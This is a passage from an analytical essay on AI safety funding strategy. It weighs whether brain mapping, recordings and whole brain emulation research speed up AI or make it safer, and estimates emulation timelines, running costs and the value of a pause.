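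The cortex doesn't start out entirely blank. In 1963 Hubel and Wiesel studied kittens that had never seen anything and found cortical cells that responded best to lines at particular angles. Byrnes could reply that spontaneous activity before birth had trained those cells. The amygdala, which he assigns to the learning subsystem, is harder to reconcile with his view. In 2014 Cory Root and colleagues showed that mice need part of it for their inborn reactions to certain smells. The thalamus is also hard to place, since Byrnes grouped it with the learning regions in 2023, whereas Chen and Macosko list it with the hypothalamus among the regions with the most varied cell types.

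The steering subsystem also changes during life. Chen and Macosko note that puberty, body fat and social rank alter the strength of competing drives. They compare this to updating a few settings in a program, unlike the gradual training of the cortex. Most neuroscientists would agree that the hypothalamus and brainstem matter greatly for innate drives and that the cortex learns. But the sharp border between these regions' roles is still a theory, so a funder who paid to map only the hypothalamus and brainstem might miss some of the drives.

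### The dispute over funding maps

The critic told Byrnes in their 2026 exchange that funders can't reliably pick out the safe projects. Many AI researchers have promised large gains in safety for a small gain in capability, and the critic thinks the results have been bad. The critic compares the funder to a buyer on a used-car lot that probably has a good deal, but the buyer can't tell which car it is.

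Byrnes replies that funders still have to examine each argument, and that the bad ones often share a mistake. Researchers see that a discovery is necessary for safe AI and publish it, without noticing that it is also necessary for any advanced AI. Somebody would have made the discovery before advanced AI arrived anyway, so publishing it early only brings the danger sooner. In his view, designing human-like drives is different because developers can build powerful AI without doing it, and perhaps nobody will ever do the work unless safety funders pay for it.

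Much depends on the funder's judgement. Suppose, for illustration, that only 20 of 100 proposals are good for safety, and that a reviewer judges both good and bad proposals correctly 80 per cent of the time. The reviewer would approve 16 good proposals and 16 bad ones. A reviewer who was right 95 per cent of the time would approve 19 good ones and 4 bad ones. Byrnes gives the critic some support, because he describes researchers who sincerely believe their work makes AI safer when, in his opinion, it only makes AI arrive sooner.

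The critic also objects that a whole-brain map includes the cortex, and that publishing it would make partial emulations easier to build. Byrnes answers that small studies have already measured what the map would show about the cortex. This answer is more convincing for mice than for humans.

Marblestone and Payne make the dual use explicit. They promise a wiring template for energy-efficient neuromorphic chips and training for students in "brain-inspired AI engineering", and they plan a workshop on neuromorphic spin-offs for the final year. They may have made these promises partly to win over Congress. A funder who cared only about safety could pay for maps of the hypothalamus, brainstem and amygdala and leave out the cortex. But other people could use the same microscopes and software on the cortex, where they would work just as well.

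The critic's deepest doubt is whether research that is safe to publish can solve the problem. An advanced AI might examine and rewrite its own motives, so its designers need to know which values would survive. The critic suspects that research on drives is harmless because it avoids the question of how intelligence works, and that nobody can understand values without addressing that question. Byrnes thinks this standard is too high, since parents try to raise children with good dispositions without proving that their values will never change. The critic answers that children already have human minds, whereas an AI's designers would have to create the whole mind.

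Byrnes's comparison works best for an AI that learns as people do. Human drives might have quite different effects in a system that learns differently, such as a language model. Byrnes expects language models to stop improving before they transform the world, so he is planning mainly for brain-like AI. If he is wrong, a map of human drives would be much less useful for safety.

These objections stem from a disagreement about how soon advanced AI will arrive. The critic thinks it is more likely than not to be over 20 years away and hopes that treaties and social pressure could delay it further. As a rough illustration, the critic would not shorten a 30-year pause to 28 years in return for a 0.1 per cent better chance of solving alignment within a decade. Byrnes thinks the chance that advanced AI is more than 20 years away is below one half. He also doubts that anyone could stop basic AI research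 around the world, so he gives more weight to preparation.

Two years is a very large speedup to expect from a brain map, however. By the central estimate for average neuroscience, spending $150 million brings AI forward by about 1.2 days. The maps would have to be about 600 times as useful to AI developers as average neuroscience to bring it forward by two years. If Byrnes is right about what maps contain, they are less useful to developers than average neuroscience. The critic's bargain applies better to a project that might discover how the cortex learns.

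### What other grants would buy

Most large recordings of brain activity come from the cortex, partly because microscopes can't see individual cells deep in a living brain. Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Building AI simulations of the human brain* discusses a digital twin of the mouse visual cortex that Andreas Tolias built from such recordings. By Byrnes's reasoning, these recordings have the wrong balance, because they can follow an animal while it learns, which a map of dead tissue can't do, but mostly miss the hypothalamus and brainstem. Better ways to record from deep regions would improve the balance. For example, researchers at the company Merge are trying to make ultrasound sharp enough to detect the activity of single cells throughout the brain.

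Recordings of the cortex may also help safety. In 2019 Zhe Li and colleagues trained image recognition networks to represent pictures somewhat as a mouse's visual cortex does. The networks did as well as ordinary ones on clean images and much better on noisy ones. They also withstood some images altered to fool them. This is evidence that brain data can make an AI more reliable, but coping better with noise also makes a network more capable, and the experiment did not address motives.

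Models of single neurons involve a similar trade-off. In 2021 David Beniaguev and colleagues found that an artificial network needed five to eight layers to reproduce how one cortical neuron responds, millisecond by millisecond. This suggests that real neurons do far more than the units in AI systems, but developers can already get the same kind of computation by stacking simple units in layers. They would be more interested in a model of how a neuron changes while an animal learns. Neither kind of model explains why people care about each other, so the safety benefit would come mainly through emulation.

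Research on single cells can also make wiring maps more informative. Holler and colleagues showed in 2021 that the size of a synapse in the mouse cortex predicts its strength. With a map sharp enough to measure synapses, researchers could therefore estimate how strongly one neuron influences another. This would help emulation researchers and, to a lesser extent, anyone trying to copy a piece of cortex.

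A brain-computer interface gives AI developers little unless it records from many more cells. *Digital people could make AI safer* suggests that fast interfaces might arrive long before emulation and help with alignment. One hope is that people could supervise AI more closely by exchanging information with it faster. But Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimated in 2024 that human behaviour conveys only about 10 bits per second, far less than the senses take in. If slow thinking causes the limit, a faster connection won't remove it. The critic would accept some risk for an interface that made people more intelligent, but doesn't see how one would work.

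The critic prefers to enhance human intelligence by other means, hoping that cleverer people could solve alignment. Genetic methods don't have to reveal how the brain computes, so they would give AI developers very few ideas. But they are slow and, for now, weak. Ehud Karavani and colleagues calculated in 2019 that choosing the best of ten embryos with the genetic predictors of the time would raise a child's expected IQ by about 2.5 points. The child would need about twenty years to become a researcher. Byrnes adds that cleverer people would be better at building AI as well as making it safe, so the world could end up in much the same position.

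Some neuroscientists aim their work directly at AI safety. In 2024 Patrick Mineault and colleagues published *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, a roadmap that covers digital twins, brain-like designs, training AI on brain data, and using neuroscientists' methods to study what happens inside artificial networks. Marblestone and Payne's later proposal and Chen and Macosko's later review both argue that the brain's reward circuits could guide the design of safer AI.

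The projects in the roadmap differ widely in risk. Neuroscientists have long worked out what a network does by recording from its parts and disabling them one at a time. Applying those methods to an AI requires no new brain data and gives developers no new learning algorithm, although it could help them find and fix weaknesses. But a more brain-like design might make AI more capable, whether or not it also made AI safer. A funder can therefore learn very little from the label "AI safety" about whether a project will do more to improve safety or capability.

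### The Stanford Digital Brain Project

A project announced in November 2026 shows how a funder might apply these distinctions. Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026) describes a plan to build the most detailed predictive model yet of the human brain. According to The Transmitter, researchers aim to collect about 14,000 hours of brain imaging from roughly 100 people over five years. The venture capitalist Mark Stevens, his wife Mary and the philanthropist Clara Wu Tsai are paying for it, but Stanford has not disclosed the amount.

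The researchers will scan each person in two ways, one after the other. Functional MRI with a very strong magnet tracks blood flow to within about a millimetre. Magnetoencephalography (MEG) picks up the magnetic fields of active neurons with millisecond timing through sensors that people can wear while moving fairly naturally. They will run ten campaigns, each adding another area of mental life. In the first, people will watch and listen to everyday scenes, direct their attention, answer questions about what they remember and describe what happened.

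None of these measurements can isolate the activity of a single neuron. A cubic millimetre of human cortex contains more than 10,000 neurons, and the scanner measures their combined effect on the blood supply. If one neuron fires ten times and its neighbour doesn't fire, the signal may look the same as if each had fired five times. So AI developers would learn almost nothing from the recordings about how individual synapses change during learning.

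They would not reveal much about innate drives either. The human hypothalamus is about four cubic centimetres, so a scanner with millimetre resolution would divide it into only about 4,000 points, each containing many kinds of cell. MEG detects deep sources poorly. The first campaign also concentrates on attention, memory and language, which depend heavily on the cortex. Byrnes wrote in 2023 that he would happily trade 20 functional MRI papers for one that traced the connections between neurons.

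The project's most ambitious idea, which the Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute calls the "super-resolution modeling hypothesis", could change this assessment. The idea is that a model that has to match the blood-flow data, the magnetic data and people's behaviour all at once might also predict brain activity in finer detail than either scanner can record. This is possible in principle, because each source of data rules out some explanations that fit the others, but many patterns of firing could still fit all three. The researchers plan to test the model on new conditions, on other teams' data and against simpler models. Confirming the hypothesis would also require comparing the model's finer predictions with recordings from electrodes that surgeons sometimes implant in people's brains to locate the source of epileptic seizures.

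The project will make its models, data and code available to researchers worldwide, with controlled access to some of the data. AI developers might gain more from the modelling than from the scans. The team plans to use new machine learning methods for predicting what happens next in the world. Better prediction methods could be useful in robotics or video software even if the brain model failed.

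If the project cost $100 million, the average for neuroscience would imply a speed-up of about 0.8 days. The project's coarse measurements are a reason to expect less than that, and its new modelling methods are a reason to expect somewhat more. The safety benefit is probably also small, because a good model of how people perceive and describe events might help developers check whether an AI interprets a scene as people do, but it would not show what makes people kind. The project's value to medicine and neuroscience is a better reason to fund it than any effect on the order in which AI and emulation arrive.

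### Evidence and conjecture

| What the money buys | What researchers have shown | What AI developers might gain (conjecture) | What safety might gain (conjecture) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-brain connectomes | Deep regions have the most varied cells, and synapse size predicts strength in mouse cortex | Little from mouse cortex, perhaps more from human cortex | Clues to the circuits behind social drives, if they arrive in time |
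| Large recordings of the cortex | Models can predict activity in mouse visual cortex, and matching it made image networks more robust | Clues to how the cortex learns | More reliable perception, but little about motives |
| Models of single neurons | One cortical neuron's fast responses take a network of five to eight layers to copy | Little from fast responses, possibly a lot from rules of learning | Mainly a step towards emulation |
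| Brain-computer interfaces | Paralysed people can control a cursor | Little, unless recordings grow enormously | Closer supervision of AI, if slow thinking isn't the limit |
| Human intelligence enhancement | Calculations suggest small gains from choosing embryos | Few ideas, but more capable AI researchers | More capable safety researchers, probably decades from now |
| Neuroscience aimed at AI safety | Brain data can improve robustness, but nobody has shown that a copied social circuit makes AI safer | Anything from almost nothing to a better design | Better inspection of AI systems and better-designed rewards |
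| Stanford Digital Brain Project | No results from the planned 14,000 hours yet | New modelling methods, and more if super-resolution works | A check on whether AI perceives scenes as people do |

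## Should brain emulation come before AI, and can it still?

People who fund brain emulation to reduce the danger from AI assume that the world would be safer if emulated people arrived before human-level AI, and that there is still time for this to happen. Researchers have argued about the first assumption since at least 2009. The second has become harder to believe as AI has improved.

### How opinion changed

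The modern discussion began with *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a technical report from Oxford University that set out the scanning, modelling and computing a human emulation would need. According to the LessWrong forum's entry *Whole brain emulation*, Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that human emulation would be possible before mid-century if technology kept improving at the same rate and enough people invested in it.

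Many people who worried about AI liked the idea of developing emulation first. *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?* (Salamon, 2011) cites an informal poll at a 2009 workshop, where the vast majority of participants thought emulation would be a safer route to advanced AI. They had chosen to attend a workshop on the subject, so the poll is weak evidence of what experts in general thought.

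Participants in a 2011 workshop put the chance of a good outcome at only about 14 per cent if de novo AI came first, yet their report, by Anna Salamon and Luke Muehlhauser, advised against speeding up emulation technology. *What is the value of strategy vs. object-level progress*, an online discussion of the report, quotes the reasoning. The participants thought that work on emulation would, if anything, bring superintelligence sooner, and that having less time to prepare made a good outcome less likely. They used timing as a "tiebreaker", which implies that they thought the other considerations were fairly evenly balanced. They admitted that their way of collecting opinions had many shortcomings.

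One reader asked whether the same reasoning counted against speeding up de novo AI, and a defender of the report agreed that it did. The advice was therefore not to hurry any of these technologies. It left open which order would be better if people developed all of them anyway.

### Why emulation first might be safer

The main argument is that an emulation would already have human values. The designers of an AI built from scratch have to specify what they mean by fairness or happiness, or find a way for the AI to learn it, and Eth thinks they could fail even after a large effort. An emulation of a kind person would be kind without anyone having to define kindness. Eth also expects emulations to be easier to check, because psychologists and psychiatrists already know how to recognise antisocial tendencies. Even a malicious emulation would be one more human-level mind among billions, and none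 of those has taken over the world.

People could also prepare for emulations because they know roughly how humans behave. They could decide whom to scan, what work to give the copies and how to supervise them years before the technology existed. It is much harder to plan for an AI whose design nobody has thought of yet.

Emulated researchers might also have more time to make AI safe. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk on joint work with Carl Shulman, Salamon gives the example of a project four years ahead of its rivals, as the United States was with the nuclear bomb. If the project could run emulations a thousand times faster than a brain, its emulated researchers would experience those four years as four thousand. Computers would also seem to them to improve very slowly, making dangerous experiments easier to track.

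Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) give another argument for developing emulation early in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*. If emulation arrives while computers are still slow, few emulations can run at first and society has time to adjust, whereas after decades of further hardware progress, billions of copies might appear almost at once. They also suggest, with less confidence, that scanning brains before scientists fully understand them may be safer, because more emulated people would then exist at the start.

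### Why it might not be

Nick Bostrom's main objection in *Superintelligence* (2014), as Eth explains it, is that the world would still have to face de novo AI after emulation. De novo AI isn't limited by the brain's design as emulations are, so somebody would probably build it eventually. The world would then go through two dangerous transitions instead of one. Salamon accepts that emulation isn't a stable stopping point, since emulated programmers could design AI faster than living ones, but she thinks emulation would probably improve the odds of a good outcome.

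The extra thinking time may not help much if everyone gets it. In the discussion of the 2011 workshop, one participant argued that careless AI developers would use emulations as readily as careful ones, so the race between them would speed up. Another replied that whoever was well ahead in emulation would have little reason to hurry on to AI, because the emulations would already give them most of what they wanted. The first answered that people might hurry anyway, out of stupidity. Much therefore depends on whether one cautious group gains a clear lead, which emulation does not guarantee.

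Copying people creates its own dangers. Salamon points out that a repressive government could keep restarting a copy from a moment when its loyalties suited the regime, and that a large group of identical copies might seize power. An emulation would probably be conscious, so restarting it this way could also seriously wrong that person.

Competition could lead firms to choose whom to copy for productivity rather than ethics. Eth expects the first emulations to be more ethical than average, because the public would demand it. But the economist Robin Hanson forecasts that if emulations were cheap, most would be copies of the most productive workers and would work long hours for subsistence wages. Eth thinks such workers would probably make fewer mistakes than living people, but the firms that employed them might spend less on safety.

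Eckersley and Sandberg think the risks of emulation depend heavily on computer security. If thieves can easily steal processing time, emulation is more likely to upset the balance of power between countries. Publishing emulation methods makes emulation safer if owners can protect the computers that run it, because no single group controls the technology, but may make it more dangerous if they can't. Eckersley and Sandberg tentatively favoured open research, which would make partial results easier for AI developers to use.

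Finally, a copy with small errors might not keep the original's values. Eth argues that brains tolerate small disturbances, but *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* points to a kind they tolerate badly. People can lose a lot of brain tissue and still think and speak, but antidepressants change how they process emotion, and a single changed amino acid in one enzyme measurably affects how they think. If an emulation's learning rules were slightly wrong, it might gradually change as a person does after years on a drug. The scan would also kill the original, so researchers could not compare how the two changed over time.

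Eth sums up the danger of near misses with a J-shaped curve. As AI becomes more like a brain, it first becomes less safe, and it becomes safer only when it is very close to a real human brain. Neuromorphic AI is near the bottom of the curve. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argues that partial emulations would give AI developers dangerous abilities long before anyone could emulate a human brain that closely.

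### A worked comparison

An example with invented numbers shows how these arguments combine. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 30 per cent if de novo AI comes first and 40 per cent if neuromorphic AI does. If emulation comes first, it carries a 10 per cent risk. De novo AI follows later, with a risk of 15 per cent instead of 30, because emulated researchers have helped to prepare for it. The probability of getting through both transitions is 0.90 × 0.85 = 0.765, so the combined risk is 23.5 per cent.

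Emulation first is then the safest order, but a push for emulation might still do harm. Every percentage point of probability that moves from "de novo AI first" to "emulation first" saves 6.5 hundredths of a point of risk, and every point that moves to "neuromorphic AI first" adds 10 hundredths. If a push adds a points to emulation and b points to neuromorphic AI, it reduces the overall risk only when

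6.5 × a > 10 × b

The push therefore has to add more than about 1.5 times as much probability to emulation as to neuromorphic AI. The result depends heavily on how much emulated researchers would reduce the later risk from de novo AI:

| Later risk from de novo AI | Combined risk if emulation comes first | Points for emulation needed to offset each point for neuromorphic AI |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14.5% | 0.65 |
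| 15% | 23.5% | 1.5 |
| 20% | 28% | 5 |
| 25% | 32.5% | No amount is enough |

Unless emulated researchers cut the later risk from 30 per cent to below about 22 per cent, it would be better for de novo AI to come first. Bostrom's objection and the hope of extra thinking time therefore have to be judged together.

The sum also leaves out timing. A push that raised the chance of emulation by five percentage points and of neuromorphic AI by two would lower the overall risk by an eighth of a percentage point. If losing a year of preparation adds one point of risk, that benefit would disappear if the push also brought AI forward by six or seven weeks. Participants in the 2011 workshop were worried about this kind of speedup.

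Nobody has measured how much a push for brain emulation would speed up emulation and how much it would speed up AI. Salamon lists three things that emulation needs: faster hardware, better brain imaging, and enough computational neuroscience to interpret the images. All three would also help developers of brain-like AI. She expects computational neuroscience to be the bottleneck. That is a problem for putting emulation first, because computational neuroscience would also help those developers the most. Work on imaging probably helps emulation more relative to AI, but imaging alone may not bring emulation much closer.

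### When could a human emulation arrive?

If emulation has no realistic chance of arriving before AI, pushing for it can bring almost none of the benefits of having it first. Forecasts of when a human brain will be emulated vary widely, and most depend on conditions that nobody has met yet.

| Forecaster | Date of first human emulation | Main condition or qualification |
|---|---|---|
| Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) | Possible before 2050 | Technology trends and investment continue |
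| Anders Sandberg, later forecast | Median of 2064 | For the technology first becoming available |
| Robert McIntyre (2023) | Possible within five years | AI learns to interpret brain structure |
| Max Schons (2026) | Late 2040s | An accurate emulation of an insect or fish brain comes first |

Sandberg's median comes from *Will whole brain emulation arrive before other forms of AGI?*, which adds that researchers tend to expect other kinds of AI to come first. Schons, who led the 2025 report on the state of brain emulation, estimates in an article for Asimov Press that the first convincing mouse emulation would cost about $1 billion and arrive in the 2030s, and that a human one would cost tens of billions. He calls these estimates optimistic. The costs could easily be ten times higher. The mouse emulation could take ten years longer and the human one 20 to 50 years longer, which would put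 a human emulation between the late 2060s and the end of the century.

The emulations Schons expects would also be of limited use for safety. He thinks researchers will combine data from many brains, so the first human emulations would be generic, without any particular person's memories and character. But the case for emulation first relies on copying somebody trustworthy. A generic brain would have human drives of some kind, but no record of good behaviour to check.

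McIntyre, who founded the brain preservation company Nectome, made his forecast at an Oxfordshire workshop described in Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023). He thought technicians could scan every synapse in a human brain within a year for less than $100 million. More than three years later, nobody has mapped even a whole mouse brain. The 2026 essay estimates that the microscopes for a human scan would cost about $4 billion, even with improvements to current methods.

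The essay's author expects human-level AI within 20 years and probably within five to ten, which means between about 2031 and 2036. If Schons's optimistic date means 2048, emulation would arrive 12 to 17 years after human-level AI. For emulation to come first, researchers would have to finish 22 years of work in less than ten, and possibly less than five.

AI's rapid gains on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles and on open mathematics problems make the earlier dates for human-level AI more plausible, while even the best simulated fly can't learn. Puzzles and proofs don't test everything people can do, and AI still struggles with physical skill, so human-level AI may take longer than these gains suggest. But emulation would catch up only if human-level AI took much longer.

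### What would an emulation cost to run?

The essay's central estimate is that a human emulation would need about 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 processors, or the equivalent in newer chips, and would cost $40,000 an hour. The number of processors depends mainly on memory. The program has to store the current state of every synapse, which takes between 1 and 3.5 petabytes (millions of gigabytes), depending on how many weak synapses it can leave out. Each processor holds 80 gigabytes, so the emulation would need roughly 10,000 to 40,000 processors. At $2 per processor per hour, that comes to $20,000 to $80,000 an hour.

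The emulation also couldn't run much faster than a person thinks. It would advance in steps of a tenth of a millisecond of brain time, and every processor would have to finish one step before any could start the next. At five times human speed, each step could take at most 20 millionths of a second. Updating the neurons would take about 11 of these, leaving about nine for messages between processors. At ten times human speed, each step could take at most ten millionths of a second, which isn't enough even to update the neurons.

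A limit of five times human speed greatly weakens the argument from extra thinking time. A project with a four-year lead would get 20 years of thought from each emulated researcher rather than 4,000. It could run more copies instead, but by the essay's figures, all the world's AI processors at the end of 2026 could run only about 2,000 emulations, and 1 per cent of those processors could run 20. This supports Eckersley and Sandberg's view that early emulations would change the world gradually, but it also means there would be too few of them to do much against AI.

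An hour of an emulated person's thought would cost between $8,000 and $40,000, compared with about $200 for a senior professional. At the 2023 workshop, the researcher Jacob Cannell argued that emulation is economically viable only if it costs no more than equivalent AI. A government that wanted emulations for safety might pay more. At the central estimate, running 20 of them for a year would cost about $7 billion. At five times human speed, they would do as much thinking as 100 people working around the clock.

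These estimates assume a fairly detailed model of each neuron and today's kind of processor. Michael Andregg, who spoke on computing at the same workshop, expects the cost to fall over the next five to ten years, and a simpler model might be accurate enough. Developers could also train a smaller network to imitate the emulation. That would probably work for a few seconds of behaviour, but nobody knows whether the imitation would still think like the original after months of new experience, as a trusted researcher would have to.

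### What remains if AI comes first?

Human-level AI could do much of the research that emulation still needs, such as tracing neurons and designing experiments, but it couldn't make cells grow faster. The essay estimates that working out how neurons change would take another 3 to 12 months, because each batch of laboratory neurons needs 1 to 3 months to mature. Scanning a mouse and testing its emulation would take 2 to 4 months, and scanning a human 2 to 4 more. Each stage depends on the one before, so the total is 7 to 20 months, and a year or more is realistic if anything goes wrong.

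The scan would also require a large factory. Finishing it in one year would take around 16,000 specialised microscopes, and the world currently makes a few hundred similar research microscopes a year. Finishing in three months would take four times as many. If the team then found that it had failed to record an important molecule, it would have to start again with another person's brain.

By that time, AI would probably be better than the emulation at almost any intellectual task. Supporters might still want copies of trusted people to supervise AI or help design its successors. The essay argues that living people with good AI tools could do the same work at a tiny fraction of the cost. Emulations could be copied and sped up, but this advantage would be small because only tens of them could run, at up to five times human speed.

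Another proposal is to make an emulated person gradually more intelligent, so that the first superintelligence starts out with human values. Other developers would have to stop improving AI meanwhile, since AI would be easier to improve. The changes might also alter the person's values, and this would probably be harder to detect in an emulated brain than in a system whose designers chose its structure.

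Researchers could instead study an emulation as a working example of human values. They could stop the emulated brain at any moment, change one thing and run it again, which they can't do with a living person. The essay's author doubts that they would learn much of importance this way, because language models already contain a detailed picture of human moral reasoning and researchers can simply interview people. Language models and interviews are better evidence of what people say about their values than of how their brains produce them. But on the essay's timeline, the results would arrive after developers had made their most important decisions about AI.

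### If governments paused AI

According to the essay, emulations could still matter in one situation. Governments might recognise that human-level AI was becoming dangerous and pause its development everywhere, which would give emulation time to arrive. Money spent on emulation today would then help if it made emulation arrive just before the pause collapsed instead of just after.

The essay estimates that $100 million spent now would bring emulation forward by about 0.3 months, or nine days. The gain is small because human-level AI could quickly repeat most of the work done before it arrives. If human-level AI is five years away, for example, everything the field achieves before then might save one month of work afterwards, and the $100 million would pay for about 30 per cent of that progress. If it is ten years away, the field might save two months, but the money would pay for only about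 15 per cent of the progress.

To find the value of those nine days, the author assumes that the pause has the same chance h of collapsing in every month. The chance that it lasts for t months is then e^(−ht), where e is about 2.718. If emulation takes T months to build and the grant saves Δ months, the chance that the pause collapses during exactly the period saved is approximately

gain = h × Δ × e^(−hT)

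Saving nine days makes almost no difference if h is very small, because the pause will almost certainly last until emulation is ready, or if h is very large, because the pause will collapse long before then. The gain is greatest when h = 1/T, where the average length of a pause equals the time needed to build an emulation. The gain is then Δ/(eT). For a build time of 12 months, this is 0.3/(2.718 × 12), or about 0.9 per cent.

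| Average length of pause | Chance that it lasts a year | Chance that saving 0.3 months makes the difference |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2% | 0.2% |
| 6 months | 14% | 0.7% |
| 1 year | 37% | 0.9% |
| 2 years | 61% | 0.8% |
| 10 years | 90% | 0.2% |

The author takes 0.3 per cent as a realistic figure and multiplies it by a 10 per cent chance that emulations would be useful at all and a 10 per cent chance that countries could agree on a pause. If having emulations in time would cut the risk of catastrophe by ten percentage points, the $100 million would reduce that risk by about three in a million.

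The same grant might also bring AI forward by 0.8 days. Three in a million divided by 0.8 days is about 0.14 percentage points per year, so the grant does more harm than good if an extra year of preparation for AI would reduce the risk of catastrophe by more than that. Most people who worry enough about AI to fund emulation would expect a year to reduce the risk by much more. But the essay's two 10 per cent figures are guesses, and putting both at 50 per cent would make the benefit 25 times as large.

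A constant chance of collapse is also a simplification. Countries might keep a pause going if they could see that emulation was nearly ready, but a country that expected a rival to finish first might abandon the pause.

If the pause began before human-level AI existed, emulation would take decades instead of a year, so the grant would have to save far more time to matter as much. With 22 years of work remaining, it would need to bring emulation forward by about six and a half months to reach the same 0.9 per cent. That may be achievable, because $100 million is several times the field's yearly budget and no AI would soon redo the work the grant funded. People who expect a long, early pause, which the critic of emulation research hopes for, therefore have a better reason to fund emulation than people who expect a short, later one. But the critic would still object to the partial emulations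 that researchers would produce along the way.

### If AI stalls, or somebody pays for a crash programme

Some supporters, including Koene, think AI will not arrive on schedule. Koene wants emulation research as insurance against a stall around 2030. If AI has not reached human level by then, emulation could catch up. One advantage of this view is that events will test it within a few years. AI results from 2026 don't look like a stall, but they can't show what will happen once spending grows more slowly.

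A stall would help neuromorphic AI as well as emulation. Koene wants researchers to emulate whole brains partly because he thinks AI researchers will need to learn how different parts of the brain combine their methods. AI companies with large budgets and no better ideas would have good reason to study the same findings, and they might then build neuromorphic AI. In the worked comparison, a stall therefore raises both the probability that a push adds to emulation and the probability that it adds to neuromorphic AI.

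Other supporters accept that AI is coming soon and want to speed up emulation. According to Foresight Institute, this strategy can work only if human-level AI is not extremely close, a concerted effort can greatly speed up emulation, and that effort does not create other dangers. At Foresight's 2023 workshop, David Dalrymple, then at Oxford, presented a plan for the case where AI was ten years away. Technicians would expand brain tissue and stain it to show the receptors at each synapse, and researchers would experiment on slices of human brain and on lab-grown tissue. AI would then fill in the values the scans could not supply. At the same workshop, Lisa Thiergart, who works on AI safety, said she had cut her estimate of the time before dangerous AI from ten years to five.

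The programme would cost tens of billions of dollars, less than the world spends on AI research in a year, so a few governments or companies could afford it. The essay's author accepts that spending on the scale of the AI industry might bring emulation forward substantially, but doubts that anyone will spend that much. Even $1 billion, 10 to 50 times the field's annual spending, would be hard to use quickly because new laboratories take years to build. The author expects almost no benefit if human-level AI is less than five years away.

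Schons adds that the work involves dozens of interdependent steps, and that chemistry and physics limit how fast many of them can go. Ten times as much money can buy ten times as many microscopes, but nobody will know whether the scans contain the right information until somebody has built and tested a mouse emulation. He would start by spending about $100 million on an accurate emulation of a fly or a young fish. Even that would take years, and the mouse and human emulations would come later.

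Actual funding is far below these amounts. Foresight Institute's *Foresight’s 2025 Neuro BCI, WBE, & AGI Workshop* (2025) advertises $5 million a year in grants for neurotechnology that might make AI safer, and a $1 million prize for progress on "lo-fi" emulations, which leave out much of the brain's detail. Only lo-fi emulations have much chance of arriving before human-level AI. But the more detail developers leave out and fill in by training, the less reason there is to trust that the emulation shares the emulated person's values.
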